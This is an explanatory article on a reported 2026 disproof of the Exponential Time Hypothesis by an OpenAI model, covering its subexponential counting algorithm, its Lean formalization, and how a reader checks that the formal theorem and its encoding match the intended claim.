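# The Lean formalization of OpenAI's disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis

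## The hypothesis, the proof assistant and what OpenAI released

The Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH) is a conjecture in computational complexity theory, which studies how much time and memory problems require. Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi of the University of California San Diego proposed it in 1999. It holds that the time any algorithm needs to solve 3-SAT, a logic problem, grows exponentially with the number of variables. For 27 years researchers assumed ETH to derive limits on algorithms for other problems. In October 2026 an internal model at OpenAI found an algorithm that beats the conjectured limit, so ETH is false. OpenAI published the disproof as a paper and as a formal proof in Lean, a programming language and proof assistant that checks every step.

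### 3-SAT and subexponential time

A Boolean variable takes one of two values, true or false. A literal is a variable or its negation. A clause joins literals with "or", and a formula joins clauses with "and". If no clause has more than k literals, the formula is a k-CNF formula, and k-SAT is the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false to the variables makes the whole formula true. 3-SAT is the case k = 3. Here is a small instance, with ∨ for "or", ∧ for "and" and ¬ for "not":

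(x ∨ y ∨ z) ∧ (¬x ∨ y ∨ ¬z) ∧ (x ∨ ¬y ∨ ¬z)

Three variables have eight possible assignments. The first clause fails only when x, y and z are all false, the second only when x and z are true and y is false, and the third only when x is false and y and z are true. The other five assignments satisfy the formula (for example, x and y true and z false), so the answer to the 3-SAT question is yes. OpenAI's algorithm solves the harder problem of exact counting, which asks how many assignments satisfy the formula. Here the count is five. An algorithm that counts also answers the 3-SAT question, since a formula is satisfiable exactly when its count is above zero.

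Subtraction worked here because no two clauses fail on the same assignment. In a formula with 100 variables, one three-literal clause fails on an eighth of the 2^100 assignments, and the failures of different clauses overlap in complicated ways. Trying every assignment takes about 2^n steps for n variables. The course notes *Algorithmic Lower Bounds* (Kovacs-Deak, 2021) list two faster algorithms for 3-SAT, a deterministic one that runs in time 1.3303^n, or roughly 2^(0.41n), and a randomized one that runs in 1.308^n, or roughly 2^(0.39n). Years of work had reduced the constant in front of n, but the exponent was still proportional to n.

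A subexponential running time has the form 2^(o(n)), meaning that the exponent divided by n tends to zero as n grows. 2^(√n) qualifies, since its exponent is a tenth of n at n = 100 and a hundredth of n at n = 10,000. 2^(n/1000) does not qualify, because the ratio is always one thousandth, although the running time is only about a thousand steps at n = 10,000. The term describes long-run growth, so a subexponential algorithm is not necessarily fast. One that takes 2^(n/log n) steps, with the logarithm to base 2, is slower than one that takes 2^(n/1000) steps until n passes 2^1000.

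### ETH, SETH and what rested on them

ETH states that there is a constant c greater than 0 such that every algorithm for 3-SAT needs time at least 2^(cn). Because the same c must hold for all algorithms, refuting the hypothesis requires beating 2^(cn) for every positive c, however small. A single subexponential algorithm is enough to do this.

The Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis (SETH) states that for every ε greater than 0 there is a k for which no algorithm solves k-SAT in time 2^((1-ε)n). For long enough clauses, no algorithm does much better than trying every assignment. Kovacs-Deak puts both hypotheses in one notation. Let s_k be the smallest s (strictly, the infimum) for which k-SAT has an algorithm with running time O(2^(sn)). Then ETH is the claim that s_3 is greater than 0, and SETH is the claim that s_k tends to 1 as k grows. The known algorithms were consistent with this. One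 by Paturi and colleagues takes time 2^(n - n/k), so its saving over brute force shrinks as k grows. SETH implies ETH, although the proof is not immediate, so a disproof of ETH also disproves SETH. OpenAI's result is that s_k equals 0 for every fixed k.

Most of the interest in ETH lay in its consequences. Lance Fortnow, a complexity theorist, gave several in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), a post on Computational Complexity, the blog he writes with Bill Gasarch. For example, if ETH holds, the Clique problem, which is to find a large set of vertices in a graph such that an edge joins every pair, needs time exponential in the number of vertices n, or 2^(Ω(n)).

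The argument turns formulas into graphs. The graph for the formula above has one vertex for each literal in each clause, nine in all. An edge joins two vertices if they come from different clauses and do not contradict each other, as x and ¬x would. A clique of three vertices contains one literal from each clause, and these literals can all be true at once, so the clique gives a satisfying assignment. The x of the first clause, the y of the second and the x of the third form such a clique. In general, m clauses produce at most 3m vertices, and a fast algorithm for Clique would give a fast algorithm for 3-SAT.

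But m can be far larger than n. Impagliazzo, Paturi and Francis Zane solved this problem with their Sparsification Lemma. For any ε greater than 0, it replaces a k-CNF formula with at most 2^(εn) formulas, each with only a constant times n clauses. The original is satisfiable exactly when at least one of the new formulas is. Each new formula gives a graph with a constant times n vertices. Since ε can be arbitrarily small, a subexponential algorithm for Clique would contradict ETH.

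Fortnow's second example is finding a small clique, of size k, in a graph with n vertices. Checking every set of k vertices takes time of order n^k. If ETH holds, no algorithm can find the clique in time f(k)·n^(o(k)) for any computable function f, so checking every set is essentially optimal.

Fortnow cautions that such conclusions do not become false merely because ETH is false. He is right about the second example, which has lost its supporting argument but may still be true. The first is false, because Clique can also be translated into 3-SAT. Each vertex gets a variable that means "this vertex is in the clique", each pair of vertices not joined by an edge gets a clause that excludes it, and further clauses describe a small circuit that counts the chosen vertices. The circuit adds only a constant number of variables per vertex, so a subexponential algorithm for 3-SAT yields one for Clique.

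### Lean, its kernel and Mathlib

Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* (2026) describes a formal proof as one that reduces every line of an argument to steps so basic that a computer can verify each one. In Lean, an author writes definitions, then a theorem that uses them, then a proof. The proof usually uses automated procedures to fill in routine steps. Lean expands the whole proof into one fully explicit object, and the kernel, a small core program, checks that this object proves the theorem as written.

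Because of this design, only a small part of the system has to be trusted. A correct kernel rejects any invalid step, whether it comes from a bug in the automated procedures or a mistake by a mathematician, a student or a language model. Readers still have to check for two gaps, both easy to find. The author may have added axioms, which are statements that Lean accepts without proof, or used "sorry", Lean's placeholder for a missing proof. A file that contains "sorry" still compiles, with a warning.

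Mathlib is the community library of formalized mathematics for Lean. It contains definitions and theorems about numbers, logarithms, limits, finite sets and much else, so an author who imports it doesn't have to prove those theorems again. The kernel checks Mathlib's proofs as it does any others. If a theorem uses Mathlib's logarithm, Mathlib's definition of the logarithm is part of what the theorem means.

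A kernel cannot check whether the theorem is the one people care about. Suppose a mistake in a definition had limited "formula" to formulas with at most two literals per clause. Textbooks contain polynomial-time algorithms for deciding the satisfiability of those formulas. A theorem that they have a subexponential algorithm would be true, and its Lean proof would pass every check, but it would not disprove ETH. A person therefore has to compare the informal claim with the formal statement, which includes the theorem as written in Lean and every definition it uses.

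Popular AI (2026), in *Did OpenAI just break a fundamental rule of computer science?*, made the same point about this release on October 27, when outside examination had barely begun. The newsletter asked whether the formal statement captures ordinary 3-SAT, whether its definitions of machine and running time express a real computational bound, and whether others could reproduce the check without suspect axioms. Stefan Szeider, a computer scientist at TU Wien, addressed the first two questions in a note published the same day, *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* (Szeider, 2026). He read the Lean statement and judged that it correctly states the intended result, for a weaker but still subexponential bound. He did not assess the proof itself, which the kernel checks.

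### The release

OpenAI's model found the disproof on October 16, 2026, and OpenAI formalized it in Lean the next day. That speed would have been startling a few months earlier. In May, according to Quanta Magazine, Meta published what it presented as formalizations of 26 mathematics textbooks, but they were full of errors. By early September, Anthropic's agents had formalized the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days, in about 13 million lines of code, and experts accepted the result.

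The paper, "The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False", is dated October 25 and took longer than the Lean proof. Xu (2026) reports in *OpenAI用AI反驳了支撑计算机科学近30年的基础性假设*, an article in China Science Daily, that OpenAI had sent a first version to outside experts, including Impagliazzo, who called it "completely unreadable". The group produced a clearer rewrite before anything went public. OpenAI announced the result on October 26, together with one in harmonic analysis and one in quantum field theory. OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (2026) describes the manuscripts as "a form of raw research data" that experts still have to turn into understanding.

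For ETH the release has three parts:

- The manuscript describes a deterministic algorithm that counts the satisfying assignments of a k-CNF formula, for any fixed k, in subexponential time and polynomial space.
- The Lean files contain the formal proof.
- The scope note, a short document with the file name 378.md, sets out in prose what the formal proof covers.

According to Popular AI's description of the scope note, the formal proof covers exact counting for k-CNF formulas in a fixed encoding, with a bound on the machine's running time and a polynomial bound on the tape it uses. The time bound is subexponential but slightly weaker than the manuscript's, so the two theorems differ slightly, and only the paper supports the sharper bound. OpenAI had a formal proof eight days before the date on the manuscript, so neither is necessarily a line-by-line translation of the other.

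All three parts sit in OpenAI's public mathematics repository on GitHub, which the company had opened with a much larger release on October 6. That first batch held 722 manuscripts in 372 families of related results, and OpenAI put the number of problems attempted at roughly 4,000, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* (2026). The quality was uneven by OpenAI's own account. Fortnow's catalogue of the collection, *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), quotes a warning from the repository's introductory file that "some of the unformalized results could have issues." About a third of the results came with formal proofs, by Quanta Magazine's estimate. A paper's presence in the repository is therefore weak evidence by itself, and the Lean proof puts the ETH result in the better-supported minority. (The number 378 seems to come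 from the same system: the scope notes for the first batch carry the numbers of their families.)

### What OpenAI has and has not disclosed

OpenAI attributes the disproof to an internal model that it has not named. *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* (OpenAI, 2026) similarly credits the October 6 results to an "internal frontier model" and links that phrase to the company's September proof about the Navier-Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow. The Next Web, a technology news site, reported at the time that the Navier-Stokes model was more capable than GPT-6 Astra, then OpenAI's strongest named model, and that the effort had used about 10,000 agents over 88 hours. The same model or a successor may well have disproved ETH ten days after the October 6 release, but OpenAI has not confirmed this.

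OpenAI appears to have disclosed less about the Lean work on ETH than about its September Navier-Stokes proof. The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof* (2026) reports the company's statement that GPT-6 Astra carried out the formalization and verification of that proof in 17 hours. With the October 6 batch, OpenAI published ten summaries of the model's reasoning and an estimate of the computing used, which averaged the equivalent of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking per result. These figures describe other results and can't be applied to ETH. For ETH, the company appears to have given the two dates and little else. It has not disclosed which model wrote the Lean files, how much computing the work took, how many attempts failed, or whether people guided or corrected it. Outside experts reportedly contributed to the readable paper, but no report describes them working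 on the formalization.

These omissions hardly affect the proof's validity, since the kernel checks every proof by the same rules, whoever wrote it. They matter more for the definitions. A person or a model chose how to express "formula", "machine" and "running time" in Lean, and OpenAI has not said whether a person reviewed those choices before October 26.

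## The counting algorithm that refutes the hypothesis

For a k-CNF formula with n variables and m clauses, the manuscript's counting algorithm runs in time

(n + m)^(O(1)) · 2^(O(n·log log n/√(log n))),

with natural logarithms and hidden constants that depend on k. The first factor is polynomial, and the second is subexponential because log log n/√(log n) tends to zero. For formulas with at most a constant times n clauses, the second factor improves to 2^(O(n/√(log n))).

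The manuscript contains two algorithms, and either is enough to refute ETH. The main text develops an interpolation algorithm that falls just short of these bounds. Appendix D proves the bounds by contracting tensor networks. *Limits and Constants of OpenAI's Claimed ETH Refutation* (Dias and Lima, 2026) explains the interpolation algorithm in plain terms and works out the constants in Appendix D.

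### A sum over all assignments

With true written as 1 and false as 0, each clause becomes a polynomial that equals 1 if the assignment satisfies the clause and 0 otherwise. For x ∨ ¬y ∨ z the polynomial is 1 − (1 − x)·y·(1 − z), because (1 − x)·y·(1 − z) equals 1 only when x is false, y is true and z is false, which is the only case that violates the clause. The product of all the clause polynomials is 1 for a satisfying assignment and 0 for any other, so summing it over all 2^n assignments gives the number of satisfying assignments.

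Adding up the terms one by one takes 2^n steps. Computing the sum would take far fewer steps if the variables could be split into groups so that no clause contained variables from two groups. With 100 variables in two groups of 50, one could count the solutions for each group separately and multiply the results, trying 2^51 assignments instead of 2^100.

Hard formulas do not split like this. Dias and Lima consider random 3-CNF formulas with more than 3n clauses. They prove that, with high probability, at least a third of the clauses connect any set containing between a third and two thirds of the variables to the remaining variables. Graphs with this kind of connectedness are called expanders.

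OpenAI's algorithm avoids the problem by changing the formula gradually. It defines a sum that depends on a number T and equals the original count at T = 0. At certain other values of T, the sum splits into groups, apart from a small and controlled remainder. Because the sum is a polynomial in T, the algorithm can compute it at values where this takes little computation, then extrapolate back to T = 0.

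### Preparing the formula

The degree of that polynomial grows with the number of times each variable occurs. The algorithm therefore first rewrites the formula, without changing the count, so that every variable occurs at most three times.

The algorithm starts with a version of sparsification in which no assignment satisfies two of the new formulas, so their counts add up to the original count. *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) states this version. The lemma as used for Clique is not enough because its new formulas may share satisfying assignments, which a counting algorithm would count twice.

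The new formulas come from repeated case distinctions. When many clauses share a set of literals, one branch assumes that at least one of those literals is true, and replaces all these clauses with a single short one. The other branch assumes that all the shared literals are false, and deletes them from the clauses. Here is one such step on the formula from the introduction to 3-SAT,

(x ∨ y ∨ z) ∧ (¬x ∨ y ∨ ¬z) ∧ (x ∨ ¬y ∨ ¬z),

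whose count is five. The first and third clauses share x. If x is true, both clauses hold and the second shrinks to y ∨ ¬z, which three of the four settings of y and z satisfy. If x is false, the second clause holds and the others shrink to y ∨ z and ¬y ∨ ¬z. These require exactly one of y and z to be true, which leaves two settings. Three plus two is five, as it should be. (The manuscript branches only when the number of clauses that share the literals reaches a threshold, so it would leave a formula this small alone.)

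If k is greater than 3, the algorithm next shortens the long clauses. It introduces a new variable w to stand for x ∨ y and adds the clauses (¬x ∨ w), (¬y ∨ w) and (x ∨ y ∨ ¬w), which force w to equal x ∨ y. Since x and y determine w, the count stays the same.

Finally, a variable that occurs s times gets s copies, one for each occurrence. The clauses (¬x₁ ∨ x₂), (¬x₂ ∨ x₃), and so on up to (¬x_s ∨ x₁) make the copies equal, because if one copy is true, the next must be true, all the way around the circle. Each copy occurs in two of these clauses and in one clause of the original formula, so it occurs three times.

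On paper these steps take a page or two. Formalizing them in a proof assistant takes much more work, although none of the ideas is deep. Shortening clauses and copying variables both change the list of variables, so proving that the count stays the same requires a one-to-one correspondence between assignments to different lists. The proof has to cover every formula in the chosen encoding, including those with a variable that occurs in no clause. Such a variable doubles the count, and a careless copying step would lose that factor. For sparsification, the laborious part is bounding the number of branches, which requires an induction over a tree of formulas with explicit thresholds.

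### Interpolating back to the count

Once every variable occurs at most three times, the algorithm introduces a parameter T, which Dias and Lima call a dial. It replaces each occurrence of a variable in the clauses with a weighted mixture of variables. The weights are polynomials in T of degree at most R, and at T = 0 each mixture is the original variable. The resulting sum is H(T), and H(0) is the count. H has degree at most 3nR because there are at most 3n occurrences and each contributes degree at most R.

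Dias and Lima trace this step on a formula with three variables, here in the letters x, y and z:

(x ∨ y) ∧ (y ∨ z).

It has five satisfying assignments: the four in which y is true, and the one in which y is false and both x and z are true. The clauses share y, so the formula does not split. Now replace y in the second clause, and only there, with the mixture (1 − T)·y + T·z. If z = 1, the polynomial of the second clause equals 1. If z = 0, it equals (1 − T)·y. Three settings of x and y satisfy the first clause, and two of these have y = 1. The settings with z = 1 therefore contribute 3 to the sum and those with z = 0 contribute 2·(1 − T), so

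H(T) = 3 + 2·(1 − T) = 5 − 2T.

At T = 1, z replaces y in the second clause, which then contains only z. The formula splits into a group with x and y, which has three solutions, and a group with only z, which has one, so H(1) = 3 · 1 = 3. H is a line with slope −2, so H(0) = 3 + 2 = 5, the correct count.

The slope is harder to compute than the value. Near T = 1 the second clause still depends slightly on y, and the derivative of its polynomial there is −y if z = 0 and zero if z = 1. This links the two groups again, but holding y fixed separates them. The contribution is zero when y = 0. If y = 1, both values of x satisfy the first clause and only z = 0 contributes, which gives 2 · (−1) = −2. The manuscript generalizes this with inclusion–exclusion. To obtain all derivatives up to order q, it takes every set of at most q variables, fixes their values in every possible way, and computes a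 sum that splits in each case.

One value and one slope determine a line. In general, determining a polynomial of degree d takes d + 1 such facts, which can be values or derivatives at several points. Recovering the polynomial from them is called Hermite interpolation. With P different values of T, the algorithm needs about 3nR/P derivatives at each.

In large formulas, no value of T removes every link between groups. The algorithm therefore lets a clause depend on other groups through a few summaries, such as the number of true variables in a group. Once the values of all summaries are fixed, the groups are independent again. The algorithm repeats the calculation for every combination of values. There are exponentially many combinations, but the algorithm needs only polynomial space because it goes through them one at a time and keeps a running total.

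Dias and Lima checked the interpolation identity by brute force on 30 random formulas with four to seven variables and recovered the correct count every time. The identity should also be among the easier parts to formalize, since it concerns finite sums and polynomials. The arithmetic takes more care because at most values of T the clause polynomials are neither 0 nor 1, so H(T) is not a count and the algorithm has to work with exact fractions. A paper proof can state without details that the fractions' numerators and denominators have polynomially many digits, but a formal bound on running time has to derive this for each operation.

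### Where the factor √(log n) comes from

The saving over 2^n comes from enumerating the assignments of one group at a time. Smaller groups are cheaper, but they require more summaries or more derivatives to handle the links between them. For each value of T, the running time is the product of three factors, up to a polynomial:

- 2^(2n/r), for the assignments of one group, if there are r groups with at most 2n/r variables each.
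- (2D + 1)^(2εn), for the combinations of summary values. There are at most 2εn summaries, and each takes an integer value between −D and D.
- The number of ways to choose at most q variables and fix their values, for the derivatives, with q about 3nR/P.

Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum. The exponent is at most a constant times

n · [1/r + ε·log D + (R/P)·log(P/R)].

Each of the three terms in the brackets has to tend to zero. Write L for log n. The manuscript's main technical construction, which it calls a design, achieves these values:

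| Quantity | Meaning | Approximate size |
|---|---|---|
| r | number of groups | √L/(log L)² |
| R | degree of the weights in T | √L |
| P | number of values of T | L/log L |
| ε | number of summaries, divided by 2n | 1/(rL) |
| D | bound on the size of a summary | at most (2n)^(1/128) |

Substituting them is a matter of school algebra. The first term, 1/r, is (log L)²/√L. For the second, log D is about L/128 at most, so ε·log D is at most about 1/(128r), which is of the same order as the first. For the third, R/P is log L/√L and log(P/R) is about half of log L, so their product is again of order (log L)²/√L. The exponent is therefore of order

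n·(log log n)²/√(log n).

The square root comes from balancing the work of computing derivatives against the work of enumerating groups. Apart from powers of log L, the design uses L values of T, weights of degree √L, and √L groups. A higher degree would require more derivatives at each value of T, and fewer groups would make each group take more work to enumerate. With these choices, both amounts of work have exponents of order n/√L.

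This substitution takes a paragraph here but would be tedious in Lean. The number of groups has to be an integer, so every approximate size becomes a rounded quantity with an error to control. Some inequalities hold only when log log n is large, so the proof needs a threshold, below which the manuscript uses exhaustive search. A formal proof also has to combine explicitly the conditions behind each "for sufficiently large n", which a mathematician can leave implicit.

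The calculation assumes that the number of copied variables stays proportional to n, which holds if the original formula has at most a constant times n clauses. For general k-CNF formulas, the same method yields only an exponent of order n·(log log n)^(k+1)/(log n)^(1/(2k)). For 3-SAT, this replaces the square root of log n with a sixth root, which is still enough to refute ETH. To recover the square root for every k, the main text replaces clauses with parity checks, equations that test whether an even number of clauses in a short list fail. A check also passes when two clauses in its list fail, so the manuscript builds its checks from error-correcting codes. It then calculates modulo a high power of two.

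Dias and Lima also prove a lower bound on the running time of the version without parity checks. In each mixture, the weight of the original variable is a polynomial that equals 1 at T = 0, so the product of these weights over all occurrences also equals 1 there. If too many weights vanished at every value of T used, the product and all the derivatives in use would be zero at those values, and interpolation would give 0 at T = 0 instead of 1. So at some value of T only a few links can disappear. Under their model of running time, which counts the steps of the enumeration that the manuscript performs, the method therefore takes at least 2^(Ω(√n)) steps on random 3-CNF formulas with more than 3n clauses. This bound is far below the manuscript's upper bound, and it does not apply to the version with parity checks or to Appendix D.

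### What Appendix D adds

Appendix D removes the remaining log log n factors for formulas with at most a constant times n clauses, and leaves one such factor in the general case. It uses Boolean tensor networks. *Simulating Nondeterministic Turing Machines in Subexponential Deterministic Time* (2026), which builds on the appendix, defines such a network as a graph in which every edge can hold a bit and every vertex has a weight that depends on the bits on its edges. Contracting the network means multiplying the weights of all vertices for each possible assignment of bits to the edges, then adding up the products.

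Counting satisfying assignments is a special case. Each clause becomes a vertex whose weight is 1 if its bits satisfy the clause and 0 otherwise. Other vertices connect the occurrences of each variable, and their weight is 1 if all their bits agree and 0 otherwise. The contraction equals the number of satisfying assignments. This number is at most 2^n, so computing it modulo 2^(n+1) gives its exact value. The appendix uses arithmetic modulo a power of two throughout.

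The appendix again introduces a parameter and interpolates, but applies the method recursively. Each call replaces a network with many contractions that have at most 3/32 as many edges. When a network has shrunk to about s/√(log s) edges, where s = n + m, the algorithm tries all settings of its bits. This final step takes time about 2^(s/√(log s)), which already has the desired form.

The number of smaller contractions has the same form. The appendix replaces the main text's inclusion–exclusion with an expansion in auxiliary "mode" variables, each with a positive integer weight. The algorithm enumerates the combinations whose total weight is at most b. Counting them resembles counting the ways to write b as a sum of positive integers, and the number of ways grows exponentially in √b, much more slowly than 2^b. With N variables of each weight, there are about e^(2π√(bN/6)) combinations.

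Let M be the number of edges and u the number of powers of two that the call tracks. According to Dias and Lima, bN/6 is at least 24M²/u, so the exponent is about 2π√24·M/√u. At the start of the recursion, u is the base-2 logarithm of s divided by 2^17, rounded down. The exponent is therefore proportional to M/√(log s). If m is at most a constant times n, so is M, and the running time is 2^(O(n/√(log n))). The algorithm uses the same network for formulas with up to about n·log log n clauses, which explains the extra log log n in the general theorem. Denser formulas go through parity checks first.

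In the formalization, the recursion replaces one difficult bookkeeping problem with another. The estimate for a single call is short, but the bound must hold at every level with the same constants. The proof must also control the powers of two lost in divisions, because 2 has no inverse modulo 2^(n+1).

### How large n has to be

While the logarithm is below 2^17 = 131,072, the division by 2^17 makes u round down to zero, and the recursion cannot start. Szeider calculated from the manuscript's parameters that the algorithm in Appendix D is an exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses. For the main text's algorithm, the corresponding limit is 2^(10^10) variables.

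Even apart from those limits, the proven bound beats exhaustive search only for enormous inputs. Dias and Lima found that, for inputs with at most a constant times n clauses, the time guaranteed by Appendix D stays above 2^n unless n + m has more than a billion binary digits. This is partly due to generous constants and partly to the form of the bound. Even if the hidden constant in the general theorem were only 3, the bound would beat exhaustive search only above roughly 10^126 variables.

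Majdoddin (2026), in *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm*, compared Appendix D with the best known algorithms rather than with exhaustive search. For formulas with as many clauses as variables, he estimated that it wins only above about 2^(4.4·10^10) clauses. Improvements that he considered justified, but had not proved, would lower this to around 2^370,000. (His main subject is the algorithm in Anthropic's *A 2^(o(n)) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), which uses a different recursion.)

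On any formula that fits in a computer, the full algorithm would just try all assignments, so no experiment can show the speed-up. A program could test the algebra on small formulas, as Dias and Lima did. But the evidence for the running time has to come entirely from proof, and running the program would not reveal an error in an asymptotic estimate.

### Shorter proofs for human readers

Several researchers soon wrote versions that are easier to follow. On the blog Computational Complexity, Fortnow recommends starting with the exposition by Ryan O'Donnell, a theorist at Carnegie Mellon University. Fortnow notes that O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali, who wrote another simplified proof, both aimed for simplicity rather than the best bounds. O'Donnell's note also includes Bernardo Subercaseaux's observation that a deterministic machine can simulate T steps of a nondeterministic multitape machine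 in time 2^(O(T·(log log T)³/√(log T))).

Kintali posted his proof on October 26, the day of OpenAI's announcement. Cook (2026) quotes its abstract in *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False*, a post on his applied mathematics blog. For every fixed ε greater than 0, the paper gives a deterministic 3-SAT algorithm that uses

C_ε · (n + m + 1)^(c_ε) · 2^(εn)

bit operations, where C_ε and c_ε depend only on ε. This is exactly what refuting ETH requires. The proof combines sparsification, bounded occurrences, "spectral replacement" and rational interpolation. The first two are the preparation steps described above, and the last is the recovery of the count from values of T. Spectral methods study a graph through the eigenvalues of a matrix, so the third is presumably a simpler way to choose the mixtures.

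Kintali's paper doesn't give an explicit rate. In OpenAI's manuscript, the exponent divided by n shrinks like log log n/√(log n), while Kintali's bound allows a different algorithm for each ε, with constants that may grow in any way as ε decreases. This makes the proof much easier to organize, because the contributions of groups, summaries and derivatives to the exponent only have to total less than εn, with no need to balance iterated logarithms. Kintali's abstract also describes an algorithm only for 3-SAT, whereas OpenAI's theorem covers counting for every fixed k.

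A month later, Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass posted an 18-page refutation that they call "elementary and self-contained". Cook (2026) reported it on November 28 in *An elementary refutation of ETH* but did not give the algorithm's running time. Mazor and Pass say the main ideas are their own, but they used OpenAI's ChatGPT extensively to study the problem, test constructions and turn proof sketches into precise arguments.

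## Reading the theorem as it is stated in Lean

Popular AI inspected the scope note and the source statements in October and describes a theorem about exact counting for canonically encoded formulas of fixed width. The running time is a polynomial in the input length multiplied by

2^(O(n·(log log n)²/√(log n))),

and the tape space is polynomial in the input length. This bound is weaker than the manuscript's because its exponent contains the square of log log n, where the manuscript's contains log log n itself.

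With a hidden constant of 3, the Lean bound beats exhaustive search only above roughly 10^86,700 variables, compared with 10^126 for the manuscript's bound. For ETH this makes no difference, because (log log n)²/√(log n) still tends to zero. The square is also a clue to what the model formalized. It matches the interpolation algorithm in the manuscript's main text, not the improved version in Appendix D, so the Lean files probably follow the main text. (That is an inference from the exponent alone.)

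Written out with the quantifiers that a refutation of ETH needs, the theorem is:

> For every k there are a machine M and constants A, a and C such that, for every k-CNF formula with n variables and an encoding of length L, M outputs the number of satisfying assignments within A·L^a·2^(C·n·(log log n)²/√(log n)) steps, using at most A·L^a cells of tape.

This wording is a reconstruction, because Popular AI gives the parts of the statement but not the order of the quantifiers. A reader has to check that order in the Lean source.

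### Errors that a kernel would not catch

A mistake in a formal statement can make it too hard to prove or too easy. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about doing mathematics in Lean, has an example of the first kind. It is a two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem, in which a^n + b^n ≠ c^n for all natural numbers a, b, c and n with n at least 3. This is false because Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean accepts it as a statement, but nobody can prove it, so anyone who tried would quickly discover the mistake.

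Mistakes that make a theorem too easy are more dangerous, because the theorem can still be proved. A rounding mistake in the exponent of the ETH theorem could make the theorem either too hard or too easy. Dividing one natural number by another in Lean rounds down, so 7/2 is 3. The fraction (log log n)²/√(log n) is below 1 once n exceeds about 10^2390. If the Lean file rounded it down before multiplying by n, the exponent would be 0 for all larger n. The theorem would then say that counting takes polynomial time, which would imply P = NP, and the model would not have found a proof. If the file rounded the fraction up instead, it would never fall below 1. The bound would then be at least 2^(Cn), which exhaustive search satisfies, and the kernel would accept that proof.

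A reader can therefore concentrate on definitions that might make the theorem too easy. The amount of reading varies widely between theorems. Xena mentions a formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, a problem in algebraic geometry, that rests on more than 10,000 lines of definitions and other code beyond Mathlib. The statement of the classification of finite simple groups imports over 250,000 lines from a library, of which about 5,600 contain the relevant definitions. The ETH theorem needs definitions only of formulas, assignments, strings and a simple machine, all of which a computer scientist knows from an undergraduate course.

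The Lean code released with a paper does not always state the paper's main theorem. Xena estimates that it fails to do so for around 38 of the 290 results in OpenAI's October 6 collection that came with Lean code. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but its Lean code proves only a corollary from the paper. OpenAI had never promised that the code would prove more than that. In the ETH release, the formal theorem is the paper's main result, apart from the extra log log n.

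In *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) argue that no algorithm can reliably compare a formal statement with a manuscript. They prove that resolving the ambiguities in mathematical prose is, in general, harder than the halting problem, which no program can solve. They also argue that the Lean proof for OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result does not correspond to the written one. However, their theorem concerns arbitrary texts, and a person can still settle what one short statement means. If the formal statement correctly expresses that ETH is false, any proof of it refutes the hypothesis, even one that departs from the manuscript. But their argument does rule out taking the Lean proof as a check on the manuscript's prose.

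Few people besides Szeider reported reading the statement in the first month. Totó Busnello read both OpenAI's and Anthropic's formal statements by hand, but did not compare them with the papers. Novaknown's *Anthropic's AI-written ETH Proof Was Checked by Copies of the Same AI* (2026) reports that, as of November 28, OpenAI had not named anyone who had compared its statement with its paper. Carlos Toledo, who examined both formalizations independently, notes that the match between the Lean definition of ETH and the textbook one rests on a reading of the definitions, not a proof.

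### How a formula becomes a string

A machine works on strings of symbols, so the formal statement has to include a rule that turns each formula into a string. Programs that solve SAT problems commonly use a format in which the earlier example,

(x ∨ y ∨ z) ∧ (¬x ∨ y ∨ ¬z) ∧ (x ∨ ¬y ∨ ¬z),

looks like this:

```
p cnf 3 3
1 2 3 0
-1 2 -3 0
1 -2 -3 0
```

The top line gives the number of variables and the number of clauses. Each line below it is a clause. The numbers 1, 2 and 3 stand for x, y and z, a minus sign means "not", and 0 marks the end of the clause.

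Even with the variables numbered in this way, the formula has 1,296 such strings, because the three clauses can come in 6 orders and so can the literals within each clause. A canonical encoding might pick one of them by sorting. But if the Lean definition treats a formula as an ordered list, the 1,296 versions count as different formulas, and "canonical" may only mean that each has a single prescribed string. Popular AI does not specify which meaning applies. Either would work for ETH, since a program can sort the clauses of any formula, delete repeats and renumber the variables in polynomial time.

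If only easy formulas had a canonical form, a fast algorithm for those formulas would prove nothing about general ones. Suppose the variables in each clause had to have numbers at most ten apart. A machine could then go through the variables in order and keep a table with 1,024 entries, one for each setting of the last ten variables. Each entry would record how many settings of the earlier variables satisfy all the clauses so far. Apart from the arithmetic, this takes a number of steps proportional to n. A reader therefore has to confirm that every k-CNF formula has an encoding, or at least that a fast program can convert every formula into one that does.

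The encoding rule also has to be easy to compute. Mathematicians often call any function an encoding if it gives different objects different strings. That definition would allow an encoding that writes a formula's number of satisfying assignments in front of its clauses. The string for the example would then start with a 5, and the "counting" machine would only have to copy it. An ordinary list of clauses doesn't include this number. A reader can check whether OpenAI's encoding is an ordinary list of clauses by following the definition that produces the string.

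The encoding's length also needs checking, because the theorem allows a running time polynomial in L. An encoding that listed the formula's value for all 2^n assignments would have length at least 2^n, so exhaustive search would take time polynomial in L. In a list of clauses with variable numbers in binary, each literal needs about log₂ n bits and a sign. A formula with m clauses has length about k·m·log₂ n, so a factor polynomial in L is also polynomial in n and m, as in the manuscript. Numbering the variables in unary, with 50 marks for variable 50, would make the string longer, but its length would still be polynomial in n and m.

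"Fixed width" might mean exactly k literals in each clause or at most k. The choice doesn't matter, because a short clause can be replaced by longer ones without changing the count. For example, x ∨ y is equivalent to (x ∨ y ∨ z) ∧ (x ∨ y ∨ ¬z), because whichever value z takes, one of the longer clauses is true and the other reduces to x ∨ y.

The output also needs an encoding. An ordinary binary numeral is the obvious choice, and it has at most n + 1 digits because there are at most 2^n satisfying assignments. If the definition accepted any expression with the right value, the machine could return its input unchanged, since the formula itself can be read as "the number of satisfying assignments of this formula".

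### What n counts, and what the constants may depend on

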